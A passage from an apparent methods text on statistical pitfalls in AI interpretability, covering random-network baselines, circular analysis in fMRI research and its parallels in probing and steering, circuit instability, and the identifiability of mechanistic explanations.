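4. Repeat the whole analysis on each one, including training a new probe.
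5. Compute

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the trained network's) / (B + 1)

The 1 in the numerator stands for the trained network itself. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, each of the B + 1 networks would have a 1/(B + 1) chance of coming first. The lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100. If two of 20 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, p is 3/21, or 0.14.

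This limit matters when the researcher runs several tests. Someone who tests 12 layers separately and applies the Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of at most 0.0042 at some layer, which takes at least 239 random networks. The researcher can use fewer networks by defining T as the best score at any layer and picking the best layer in each random network too. The random networks' scores then also benefit from the search over layers, so 20 networks are enough again.

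### Measuring from a different baseline

Researchers usually compare a probe's result with guessing, but the same result can look much smaller when they compare it with one from a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three examples, each using 100 random networks.

The first was sentiment in film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer, although later layers showed an upward trend. The second was parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on random networks, and their margin was much smaller than their margin over guessing.

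In the third example, the researchers returned to a well-known claim that language models contain a map of the world. They trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, and scored them by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that a probe accounts for. R² was already about 0.45 at the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. It was still about 0.38 after the embeddings passed through layers with random weights. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations. So the model does learn something about geography in its layers, but a good part of the "map" is already in the embeddings.

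*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for meaningful features in single dimensions of a model's activations. Its numbers make the shrinkage easy to calculate. A score of 0.5 is what guessing at random would give.

| Model | Trained | Random weights | Lead over chance | Lead over random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0.301 | 0.193 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0.263 | 0.160 |
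| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 0.344 | 0.165 |

The lead falls by more than a third for Qwen and Gemma and by about half for Mistral. In the random versions of Qwen and Gemma, none of 175 candidate features reached the study's threshold of 0.75, while in the random version of Mistral, 11 did. This is decent evidence that the features come from training, but the study used only one random network per model, so by the formula above, its lowest possible p-value was 1/2.

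### Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model, but *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left it unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the direction each feature adds to the rebuilt activation. One baseline fixed the decoder at random directions, and another fixed the encoder. In a third, called "soft-frozen", the decoder's directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

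In the main result, such baselines nearly matched fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on the quality of feature descriptions and 0.69 against 0.72 on finding a single feature that identifies a given concept. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, such as changing features so that the model places Paris in Japan but still expects Parisians to speak French.

The closest matches mostly came from the soft-frozen version, which is much less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen features had plenty of room to learn. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on some measures. With a frozen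 decoder, causal editing scored 0.57 to 0.62, and the autoencoder rebuilt 58% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for a fully trained one. On single-feature identification, however, the frozen decoder tied with the trained autoencoder at 0.70 in one setting. With tens of thousands of random directions, one will usually line up with the concept by luck.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones the autoencoders recovered. In the more realistic of two versions, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The team calls its findings a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on autoencoders themselves, which seems right. If a trained and a random system get the same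 score, either training achieved nothing or the score cannot detect what it achieved.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) independently audited six measures from the standard test suite and found that two should not be used. In some settings, both gave an autoencoder worse scores the longer it trained. For single-feature identification, Chanin calculated that two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, but the trained and random systems in the headline comparison differed by only 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three training runs, which reduces the noise, but this measure could still easily miss a modest advantage for the trained autoencoder.

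A better measure can distinguish a trained network from a random one. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same activations from GPT-2, varying only the random starting values. They called a feature stable if a similar direction appeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, and about 10% almost never reappeared. When they repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, which they called a dead-salmon baseline, the share of stable features collapsed, even though features from the random network could still get high description scores. Stable features were also more important in the trained model, since removing them damaged its predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

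The random baselines show that a readable description is weak evidence for a feature, not that autoencoder features are meaningless. Anyone who credits a result to learned features should check whether random ones would do as well. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) ran this check on its own main finding. The study used an autoencoder to detect the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's activations, and found an effect about 16 standard deviations outside the normal variation between training runs. With random directions in place of the trained autoencoder, a closely related measure gave about 17. The paper still claims that fine-tuning leaves a detectable trace, but no longer that autoencoder features reveal it.

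### What a comparison with random networks leaves open

A probe can decode real information from a random network, because the information was already in the input text. The network gives the same token the same vector every time, so a review containing "awful" produces different activations from one containing "superb", and a probe can learn the difference. When a trained network does no better than a random one, the experiment has found no sign that the network adds anything to its input, but this doesn't show that the network lacks the information. Heap and colleagues make a similar point about autoencoders, which may be describing quite accurately the simple things that a random network does.

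The choice of null model also determines what the test is about:

| Null model | What a clearly better result rules out |
|---|---|
| All weights random | The input and the architecture are enough to produce the result |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | The embeddings already account for it |
| Arbitrary labels | The probe is only memorising |
| A checkpoint from earlier in training | The network could already do it at that stage |
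| Activations rotated at random | Any set of axes would do as well as the network's own neurons |

In the geography experiment, the null model kept the trained embeddings. If its embeddings had also been random, the trained network would probably have outperformed it by much more, and both results would have been correct. Some null models are useless for some methods. An ordinary linear probe performs equally well on rotated activations, so the last comparison in the table is uninformative for such probes, although it is a good test of claims about individual neurons.

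Outperforming a random network is also fairly weak evidence for a claim. A probe for test awareness could outperform every random network and still be responding to layout, as Devbunova's first probe was, because a null model tests a claim against only one alternative explanation.

Finally, a probe can pass all of these comparisons and still find something the model never uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which certain grammatical properties didn't help with the task. Probes could still detect those properties in the networks' activations, partly because the word embeddings already contained them. In artificial tasks, the networks encoded such properties well above chance even when the properties varied randomly.

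Elazar and colleagues (2021) proposed amnesic probing to test whether a model uses a property that a probe can read from its activations. They removed the directions from which a probe could read a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions. A probe's accuracy at reading a property was a poor predictor of how much the model relied on that property.

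## Circular analysis and the "voodoo correlations" dispute

A researcher can correct properly for multiple tests and still report an effect that is far too large. A common cause is circular analysis, which means selecting data because they show an effect and then measuring the effect on the same data. *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) made this problem the subject of a public dispute among neuroscientists. The paper had first circulated online as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience", which gave the dispute its name.

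### Correlations that looked too high

In the disputed studies, researchers looked for links between personality and brain activity. They scanned a group of people, scored each person on a trait such as anxiety, and correlated the scores with the activity of particular voxels. Some of the correlations were very high. In one study of 13 people, distress at social rejection correlated at 0.88 with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain. In another, proneness to anxiety correlated at 0.96 with a response to angry speech.

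Vul and colleagues found this suspicious because both measurements are noisy. The reliability of a measure is roughly how well its results correlate when researchers measure the same people twice. Random error spreads the scores out without making the two measures vary together, so on average

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Personality questionnaires rarely had reliabilities above 0.8, and fMRI measurements of single voxels rarely above 0.7. Even if a trait and a voxel's activity were perfectly correlated, researchers should therefore expect an observed correlation of about √(0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.75, which the paper gives as 0.74.

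Vul and colleagues collected 55 articles containing 274 significant correlations, many of them above this ceiling. The articles rarely explained how the researchers had calculated the correlations, so Vul and colleagues asked the authors, and 53 of the 55 teams answered. Of these, 28 had correlated the trait with every voxel separately, kept the voxels where the correlation was strong, and then used the same scans to report the correlation in those voxels.

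Vul and colleagues illustrate the problem with a mock offer to sell readers a list of stocks whose prices correlated at −0.87 with the daily temperature at a weather station on Adak Island, Alaska. They had searched 3,315 stocks over 10 trading days, selected those whose correlations passed a high threshold, and averaged those correlations.

### What selection does to pure noise

Suppose a researcher scans 10 people, measures 10,000 voxels in each, and keeps every voxel whose activity correlates above 0.8 with an anxiety score. All the numbers are random, so every true correlation is zero. With 10 people, the chance that a given voxel passes is about 0.0027, and the expected number of voxels that pass is

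10,000 × 0.0027 = 27

The 27 selected voxels correlate with anxiety at about 0.84 on average. If the researcher averages their activity and correlates that average with anxiety, the correlation is even higher, about 0.99 if the voxels are independent. This is because the researcher chose voxels that all line up with the anxiety scores, while the rest of their variation is unrelated and mostly cancels out. A scatterplot would show ten points close to a straight line, with no outliers to make a reader suspicious.

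The researcher now scans 10 new people and looks at the same 27 voxels. The average correlation across these voxels should be close to zero, usually between −0.13 and 0.13, and the chance that at least one voxel exceeds 0.8 again is about 7%.

Correcting for multiple tests would prevent most of these false positives, but it would inflate the reported correlations even more. With 10 people and 10,000 voxels, a one-sided Bonferroni correction requires a correlation of about 0.96. The researcher would usually miss a voxel with a true correlation of 0.5, and any correlation they did report for it would be at least 0.96.

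Vul and colleagues recommend using one half of the data to select voxels and the other half to measure the correlation. Each person contributes to both halves, so the number of people in the correlation stays the same, although each person's brain activity is measured less precisely. A second option is to choose voxels by a criterion unrelated to the trait, such as anatomy.

Testing a finding on data that was not used to discover it can show that the finding does not hold. In *Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?*, researchers searched half of their data and found a negative correlation between social ideology and the volume of the anterior cingulate cortex. They preregistered this correlation, publicly recording it as a prediction before analysing the other half, and it did not replicate there.

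Circular selection can also create a false contrast between groups. One of the surveyed studies reported that activity in the insula, a brain region, correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men but at −0.03 in women. A second region showed the opposite pattern. The researchers had chosen the insula voxel because it correlated with jealousy in men and the other voxel because it did so in women, so random data would have given much the same pattern.

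### The replies

Lieberman, who had co-authored the study of social rejection, defended the field with Berkman and Wager in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009). They argued that researchers perform only one test, a search of the whole brain for voxels with a reliable correlation, and that the correlations and scatterplots merely describe what the search found. Lieberman told Lehrer in an interview, *In Defense of the Value of Social Neuroscience*, that the aim is to find where in the brain an effect occurs, not how large it is.

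This is a good defence of the search, if the researchers have corrected it for multiple tests. Vul and colleagues accepted in their rejoinder, *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies”* (2009), that most studies had made this correction, and that their own simulations of pure noise may have suggested otherwise. But the defence fails if anyone interprets the size of the correlations, and the rejoinder quotes researchers who did. One paper, co-authored by Lieberman, compared a circular brain correlation with an ordinary questionnaire correlation and concluded that the brain measure explained nearly five times as much of the variance.

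Lieberman also objected to the ceiling of 0.74 because it assumed typical reliabilities, and the questionnaire in his own study was more reliable than average. Vul and colleagues conceded that they had been wrong to call any particular correlation impossible. The formula gives an expected value, which a small sample can exceed by chance, but it is still a reasonable guide to a whole literature. Of the 78 correlations above 0.74 in their survey, 66 came from circular analyses.

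The two sides also disagreed about how easily noise could produce such results. Vul and colleagues had simulated studies of 10 people, and Lieberman pointed out that the surveyed studies averaged 18. Increasing the sample from 10 to 18 people reduces the expected number of voxels with correlations above 0.8 in the example from 27 to about 0.3. But the studies that had reported correlations of 0.8 averaged only 12 people, and none had more than 16.

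Both sides agreed that selection inflates correlations but disagreed about how much. Lieberman and colleagues put the bias at about 0.12, the gap between the average circular and non-circular correlations in the survey. Vul and colleagues replied that this comparison could not measure the bias, partly because journals favour significant results, which inflates the non-circular correlations too. They knew of only one reanalysis of real data, in which the correlation fell from about 0.81 to 0.56 and the share of variance explained fell from 66% to 31%.

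Lieberman added that even small effects can matter. In one trial, aspirin explained less than 1% of the variation in heart attacks, yet the researchers stopped the trial early because withholding aspirin had become unethical. But that trial assigned people to aspirin at random, so the researchers knew that aspirin caused the small effect. A weak correlation between anxiety and a brain signal could arise because anxious people breathe faster or drink more coffee, both of which also change blood flow.

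### Small samples inflate honest results too

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but put most of the blame on small samples. Suppose a researcher tests 10 preselected brain regions in 20 people, with a true correlation of 0.4 in each region and a corrected threshold of p < 0.005. Only observed correlations of at least 0.6 are significant, so each test has a 13% chance of detecting the effect, and the significant correlations average 0.69. Even though the regions were chosen independently, reporting only the significant ones selects for inflated estimates. Yarkoni knew of no fMRI study with 50 or more people that had found a correlation of 0.8. One study of 14 people found correlations between −0.63 and −0.84, but a follow-up with 53 people found −0.28.

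Marek and colleagues (2022) later measured this inflation directly in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*. They took correlations from nearly 4,000 people as a reference, drew 1,000 smaller samples at each of many sizes, and counted how often a significant correlation was inflated or had the wrong sign. The true correlations were mostly tiny, and the strongest 1% began at only about 0.06. With 25 people, a typical sample size in the field, a correlation must reach about 0.40 to be significant at p < 0.05. A true correlation of 0.06 would therefore appear at least six times too large in any study that detected it.

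Tor Wager, who had co-written the 2009 defence, replied in 2023 with Tamas Spisak and Ulrike Bingel that models combining signals from the whole brain can replicate with moderate sample sizes. They argued that much of the reported inflation in such models disappears when researchers estimate a model's performance on people whose data they did not use to fit it. Their reply limits the demand for thousands of participants, but it relies on the remedy that Vul and colleagues had recommended.

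### How common it was

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) examined all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%). Peer review had not caught these errors. The papers' conclusions may still be correct, since a paper can report an inflated number alongside a valid test.

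Researchers often do circular analysis without noticing. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes people alternating for months between preliminary plots and preliminary tests, until they no longer know which came first. The problem also occurs in psychological testing. Edward Cureton, who dismissed such figures as "Baloney!", showed in 1950 that if psychologists choose test questions because they predict an outcome, and then check the test against the same outcome, even random data make the test look valid.

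### The same error in interpretability

Interpretability researchers often choose layers, features, steering strengths and prompts by looking at which work best. This is circular only if they report how well their choice worked on the same data they used to make it. For example, a researcher might test probes at 80 layers on the same 100 prompts, when every probe performs at chance. Each probe's accuracy would average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the layers were independent, the best probe would score about 62%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real figure would be lower, but searching over several steering strengths or thousands of features would raise it. On new prompts, the chosen probe's accuracy would average 50%.

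Steering experiments can produce a false contrast similar to the one in the jealousy study. A researcher might try 500 directions, keep the one that most reduces lying on a set of prompts, and report that it reduces lying but barely affects politeness or accuracy. Choosing the direction this way lets luck inflate its measured effect on lying, but not its effects on politeness and accuracy, so it may look specific to honesty only because of how it was selected.

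Selecting prompts by their first result is also circular. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who group neurons by their activity before a treatment. They may find that the quiet neurons became more active even if the treatment did nothing. Suppose a language model lies half the time on every prompt. A researcher keeps the prompts on which it lied in the first run, steers it along a direction that has no effect on lying, and runs it again. Lying falls from 100% to 50%, as it would have without steering.

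Choosing which transcripts to print can mislead readers even if every transcript is genuine. If 2% of a model's ordinary answers read like a confession of hidden motives, 500 answers generated under steering that has no effect will include about ten such confessions, and the researchers could print the three most striking. Readers need to know how many answers the researchers generated with and without steering, and how many in each group showed the effect. A few transcripts drawn at random would also help.

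Sometimes researchers choose boundaries after seeing the results, as the global workspace paper did when it set the limits of its "workspace" layers. That is acceptable for describing a result, but testing the boundaries requires new data.

The standard remedy in machine learning is to make every choice on a validation set and report the result on a test set the researchers have not looked at. A broader claim needs a test set that differs more from the validation set. In brain imaging, a second scan of the same people can show that a correlation holds for them, but a claim about people in general requires new people. Similarly, new prompts from the same template can support a claim about that template. A claim about deception in general needs new templates and situations, and a claim about language models in general needs other models.

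### One neuron, three meanings

Naming a neuron or feature from the texts that activate it most can go wrong in this way. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The top Quora questions were about the meanings of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences were about historical events and began with a date. The top sentences from novels described people taking out objects such as a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who had used only the Quora questions could have called it a song neuron, and testing it on more Quora questions would probably have confirmed that label.

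The team then showed two annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them whether each set was random or contained the most activating sentences. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons but for only 4 of 29 random sets, so the patterns were real. However, the annotators also both found a pattern for 27 of 33 random directions in the activation space, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

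Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to where BERT places sentences in its activation space. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be similar to one another, but what they have in common differs between datasets. The team did find directions along which a particular word became steadily more or less frequent, but some of these trends held in only one dataset.

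Labels for sparse autoencoder features can fail in the same way, because they too are usually based on the texts that activate the feature most. Scoring a label on new texts from the same collection avoids outright circularity, but it could not have exposed the mistake about the song neuron. That requires testing the label on a different collection, preferably one where it predicts something surprising.

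### Many analyses of the same data

Even researchers who never reuse data have to choose among many reasonable analyses. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same fMRI dataset and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For five of the hypotheses, between 21% and 37% of the teams reported a significant effect, so someone who read only one team's paper could have come away with either answer. Teams could disagree like this without searching for a favourable result, and a researcher who did search would have had many analyses to choose from.

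Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran a similar comparison on circuits. They varied the settings of a search for the connections that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, uses to complete a date range with a later year. When they changed how scores were averaged over prompts and what replaced a removed connection, the circuit went from 28 connections to 10, with only 3 in common. Yet the two circuits reproduced the model's answers about equally well, disagreeing with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts.

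They also kept the settings fixed and resampled the prompts, drawing 100 new datasets from the original with replacement, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index:

J = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

Across three models and three tasks, the average was 0.56. At that level, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average is at least 0.8, or about 89 shared connections.

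Part of this instability comes from the search method. Most searches estimate a connection's importance from gradients, because removing every connection in turn is slow. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of removing each connection in GPT-2, it still varied between prompts, with a standard deviation often about half the average effect. When they used the gradient estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduced a better estimate. The resulting circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as those from the leading earlier method, and often more.

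Better estimates will not remove all the variation, because the model may process different wordings differently. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on which GPT-2 had to make a verb agree with its subject. The prompts fell into two groups according to their template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. A circuit found by averaging over both groups would describe a mixture of two mechanisms. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one comprehensive circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways.

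Méloux and colleagues found much less sensitivity to wording, with an average Jaccard index of 0.80 after paraphrasing. Wu and colleagues report almost no overlap on the agreement task, which Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase, but also saw different circuits for different templates on the other two tasks. The disagreement may depend on how much the paraphrases changed the sentence. Until someone settles it, a claim to have found "the circuit" for a task should specify the wordings tested.

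Some apparent instability is harmless. Wu and colleagues measure how badly a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour by

unfaithfulness = |1 − change in the circuit's output / change in the model's output|

where the change is the response to altering the prompt, for instance from a singular subject to a plural one. If the model's output changes by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.76, the score is 0.05. If they change by 0.02 and 0.06, the gap is the same size but the score is 2, because the model barely responded to the alteration. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the extreme scores on individual prompts to this effect rather than to faults in the circuits.

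## When several explanations fit the same evidence

Some of the variation between circuits is noise, which more prompts or better estimates would reduce. But they would not show which of two explanations is right if both predict exactly the same measurements. Similarly, knowing that two numbers add up to exactly 10 is not enough to work out what the numbers are.

An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence singles it out from its rivals. The term comes from statistics, where a model with an unknown parameter θ is identifiable if different values of θ always lead to different distributions of data:

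θ₁ ≠ θ₂ implies P(data | θ₁) ≠ P(data | θ₂)

Many explanations of a neural network can fit the same data, a problem called underspecification. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder in which one internal number tracks speech and another tracks music. A second autoencoder could mix the two, for instance by storing their sum and difference, and rebuild the data just as well. The penalty that sparse autoencoders place on active features rules out some of these alternatives, but not all.

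Unlike underspecification, overdetermination is a fact about the network rather than about the description. A behaviour is overdetermined when the network has several internal pathways that could each produce it alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reducing underspecification by restricting the kinds of explanation allowed, and dealing with overdetermination by trying more varied interventions.

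### Two components that do the same job

An appendix to the same paper has an example small enough to work through by hand. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X. The output Y is 1 if A or B is 1, so Y always equals X.

Suppose two components of a model, A and B, both carry the input that determines its output. A researcher looking for the circuit behind this behaviour might start by ablating A, which here means setting it to 0. The output doesn't change, because B still carries the input. Ablating only B doesn't change the output either, so each component gets a necessity score of 0. The researcher then tests whether a proposed circuit is sufficient by ablating everything outside it. A alone reproduces the output perfectly, and so does B alone, so "the circuit is A" and "the circuit is B" both pass the sufficiency test even though they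 are incompatible explanations.

A new intervention can settle the matter, though more data of the same kind cannot. The researcher sets X to 0 and forces one component to 1. The network then outputs 1, whichever component was forced. A proposed circuit leaves everything outside it switched off, so under that explanation, forcing an outside component should have no effect.

| Proposed circuit | Reproduces the output on its own | Predicted output when A is forced to 1 | Predicted output when B is forced to 1 |
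|---|---|---|---|
| A only | yes | 1 | 0 |
| B only | yes | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | no | 0 | 0 |

Only "A and B" makes both predictions correctly. Setting A to 1 is equivalent to patching, because A would have been 1 if X had been 1.

The example is easy because the reader knows where the backup is. In a model with 1,000 components, a researcher who suspected a backup but didn't know where it was would have 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples to ablate. Some backups may also operate only on certain prompts.

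### A formal version

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this reasoning into a general framework. Researchers who want to explain a behaviour have to make three choices, whether or not they write them down:

- μ, a distribution of causal questions about the network, such as "what is the output if A is forced to 1?"
- E, the class of allowed explanations, such as all circuits or all linear probes
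- D, a measure of the error when an explanation answers a question wrongly

Let a(q) be the network's actual answer to question q, and let aₑ(q) be the answer that follows from explanation e. The risk of e is its average error:

L(e) = E[D(a(q), aₑ(q))], with q drawn from μ

The problem is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest risk, leaving aside differences the researcher decided in advance to ignore.

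Suppose X in the example is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and D is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. If μ contains only the question "what is the output?", then "A only", "B only" and "A and B" all have a risk of 0. If μ gives that question half the weight and each of the two forcing questions a quarter, "A and B" still has a risk of 0. "A only" is wrong when B is forced to 1 and X is 0, so its risk is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and "B only" has the same risk. If some explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can rule out other perfect explanations but can't create new ones.

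The framework doesn't stop researchers from choosing μ, E and D so that their favourite explanation wins, for example by leaving "A and B" out of E. The paper asks only that they report the choice, so that readers can treat it as an assumption.

It also separates four kinds of failure:

| Failure | What has gone wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The data are too few or too noisy | The circuit changes when the researcher draws new prompts |
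| Misspecification | Even the best allowed explanation fits badly | The researcher considers only single neurons, but the network spreads the information over many |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | "A only" and "B only" |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measured one thing and claimed another | A probe can decode honesty, and the paper says that the model computes it |

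More data fixes only the first problem. Comparisons with random networks detect many cases of the fourth, but they would not have helped with A and B, because both circuits describe something the network really contains.

### Counting the explanations

Most networks are too large for anyone to list every explanation that fits the evidence. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to make this possible in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

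"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" tested every possible subnetwork of a small neural network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, it then worked out which logic gates, such as AND or OR, the neurons could be computing. An interpretation counted as valid if its gates matched the activations in every layer. The circuits had about 536 valid interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in total.

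They then worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. They tested each match with interchange interventions, in which they patched the value of a step from one run into another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. In this network, 159 different assignments of steps to neurons scored 100%, including some for each algorithm.

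As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one reading of its circuits. The true numbers are higher, because the team skipped circuits that used most of the network to keep the search manageable.

These totals make the disagreement look worse than it is. The paper lists all 24 readings of one circuit from another XOR network, and many of them are similar. One first-layer neuron has three levels of activity, depending on whether none, one or both of the inputs are 1. The neuron computes "not both" if the cut-off between "off" and "on" is low, and "neither" if it is high. Some readings differ only in what a later neuron would do with a combination of inputs that never occurs. But the readings also include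 different ways of computing XOR, and choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

No one knows whether language models have the same problem. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model has to do far more than that, but it is also far larger. In one intermediate case, Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should have to show why, which seems fair.

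### Finding an algorithm in a random network

Matching an algorithm to a network in this way is called causal abstraction. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) offer it as a common language for interpretability that would keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories unconnected to the model's workings. The steps of an algorithm rarely correspond to single neurons, so researchers train a map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back. They usually require the map to be linear, roughly a rotation of the activation space. The theory does not require this, and there is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly.

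Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map between algorithm and network is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The proof also makes some fairly mild assumptions: the possible inputs are countable, different inputs never produce identical activations at any layer, every output remains reachable from every layer, and the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in order. The result holds because the activations still contain everything about the input, so a powerful enough map can itself compute the algorithm's variable and then choose an activation that makes the network give the required answer.

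In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, such maps worked even for networks that could not do the task. The networks had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm picks a name based on the order in which the names appear. They tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With non-linear maps, the interchange intervention accuracy was 100% in models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training. Linear maps came close to that only in the fully trained model.

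The claim that some map connects a given network to a given algorithm is nearly unfalsifiable, because almost any network would satisfy it. The claim becomes testable if the researcher limits the map in advance or requires it to work on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, so this test would have exposed the false match. Testing on new sentences with the old names did not expose it.

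Restricting researchers to linear maps is a reasonable default, but a linear map will miss a variable that the model stores non-linearly, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model does not use the algorithm. Some linear maps also scored higher on the task than the model did, which suggests that even these maps had partly learned the task.

### A direction that passes every test

An earlier dispute concerned patching a single direction in activation space. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that this could create what they called an interpretability illusion. Their toy network copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

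H1 = x, H2 = 0, H3 = x

output = 0 × H1 + 2 × H2 + 1 × H3 = x

H3 alone determines the output. H1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. H2 could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose a researcher patches the direction that points equally along H1 and H2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The hidden units start at (1, 0, 1). The two runs differ by (2, 2, 0) along this direction, so the patch moves the units to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The researcher would conclude that the direction carries x, although the patch worked by activating H2, which is never active in ordinary use.

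Ablation does not expose the mistake. Setting the direction to zero changes the units from (x, 0, x) to (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output becomes −x + x = 0 for every input. Keeping only the direction gives (x/2, x/2, 0), and the output is x. The direction therefore scores 1 on both necessity and sufficiency, as H3 does.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". To detect an illusion, Makelov and colleagues removed the part of a direction that the next layer ignores and checked whether patching still worked. In the toy network, H3 also counts as an illusion by this test. Patching H3 moved the output from 1 to 5, but patching only the part left after the removal moved it to 1.8. Wu and colleagues also disputed the evidence from GPT-2. The directions that Makelov and colleagues had found in its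 MLP layers had interchange intervention accuracies between 0% and 4.2%, while the model solved the task 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues interpreted this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had relied on a different measure, the change in the gap between the scores of the two names.

The reply shows that the proposed test for illusions is faulty, but not that the direction through H1 and H2 is a good explanation of how the network normally works. The recorded activations help in judging that explanation, because H2 is always 0 in them. Wu and colleagues would answer that there is more than one way to describe how the network copies its input, and that linear algebra has no preferred set of axes. They are right if the claim is only that patching the direction controls the output, but a claim about what the network does without intervention needs a reason for treating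 the individual units as special.

### Systems with known answers

A comparison with a random network shows whether a method identifies a mechanism that is not there. Researchers also need a positive control, a system whose workings they already know, to test whether the method identifies the right mechanism when there is one.

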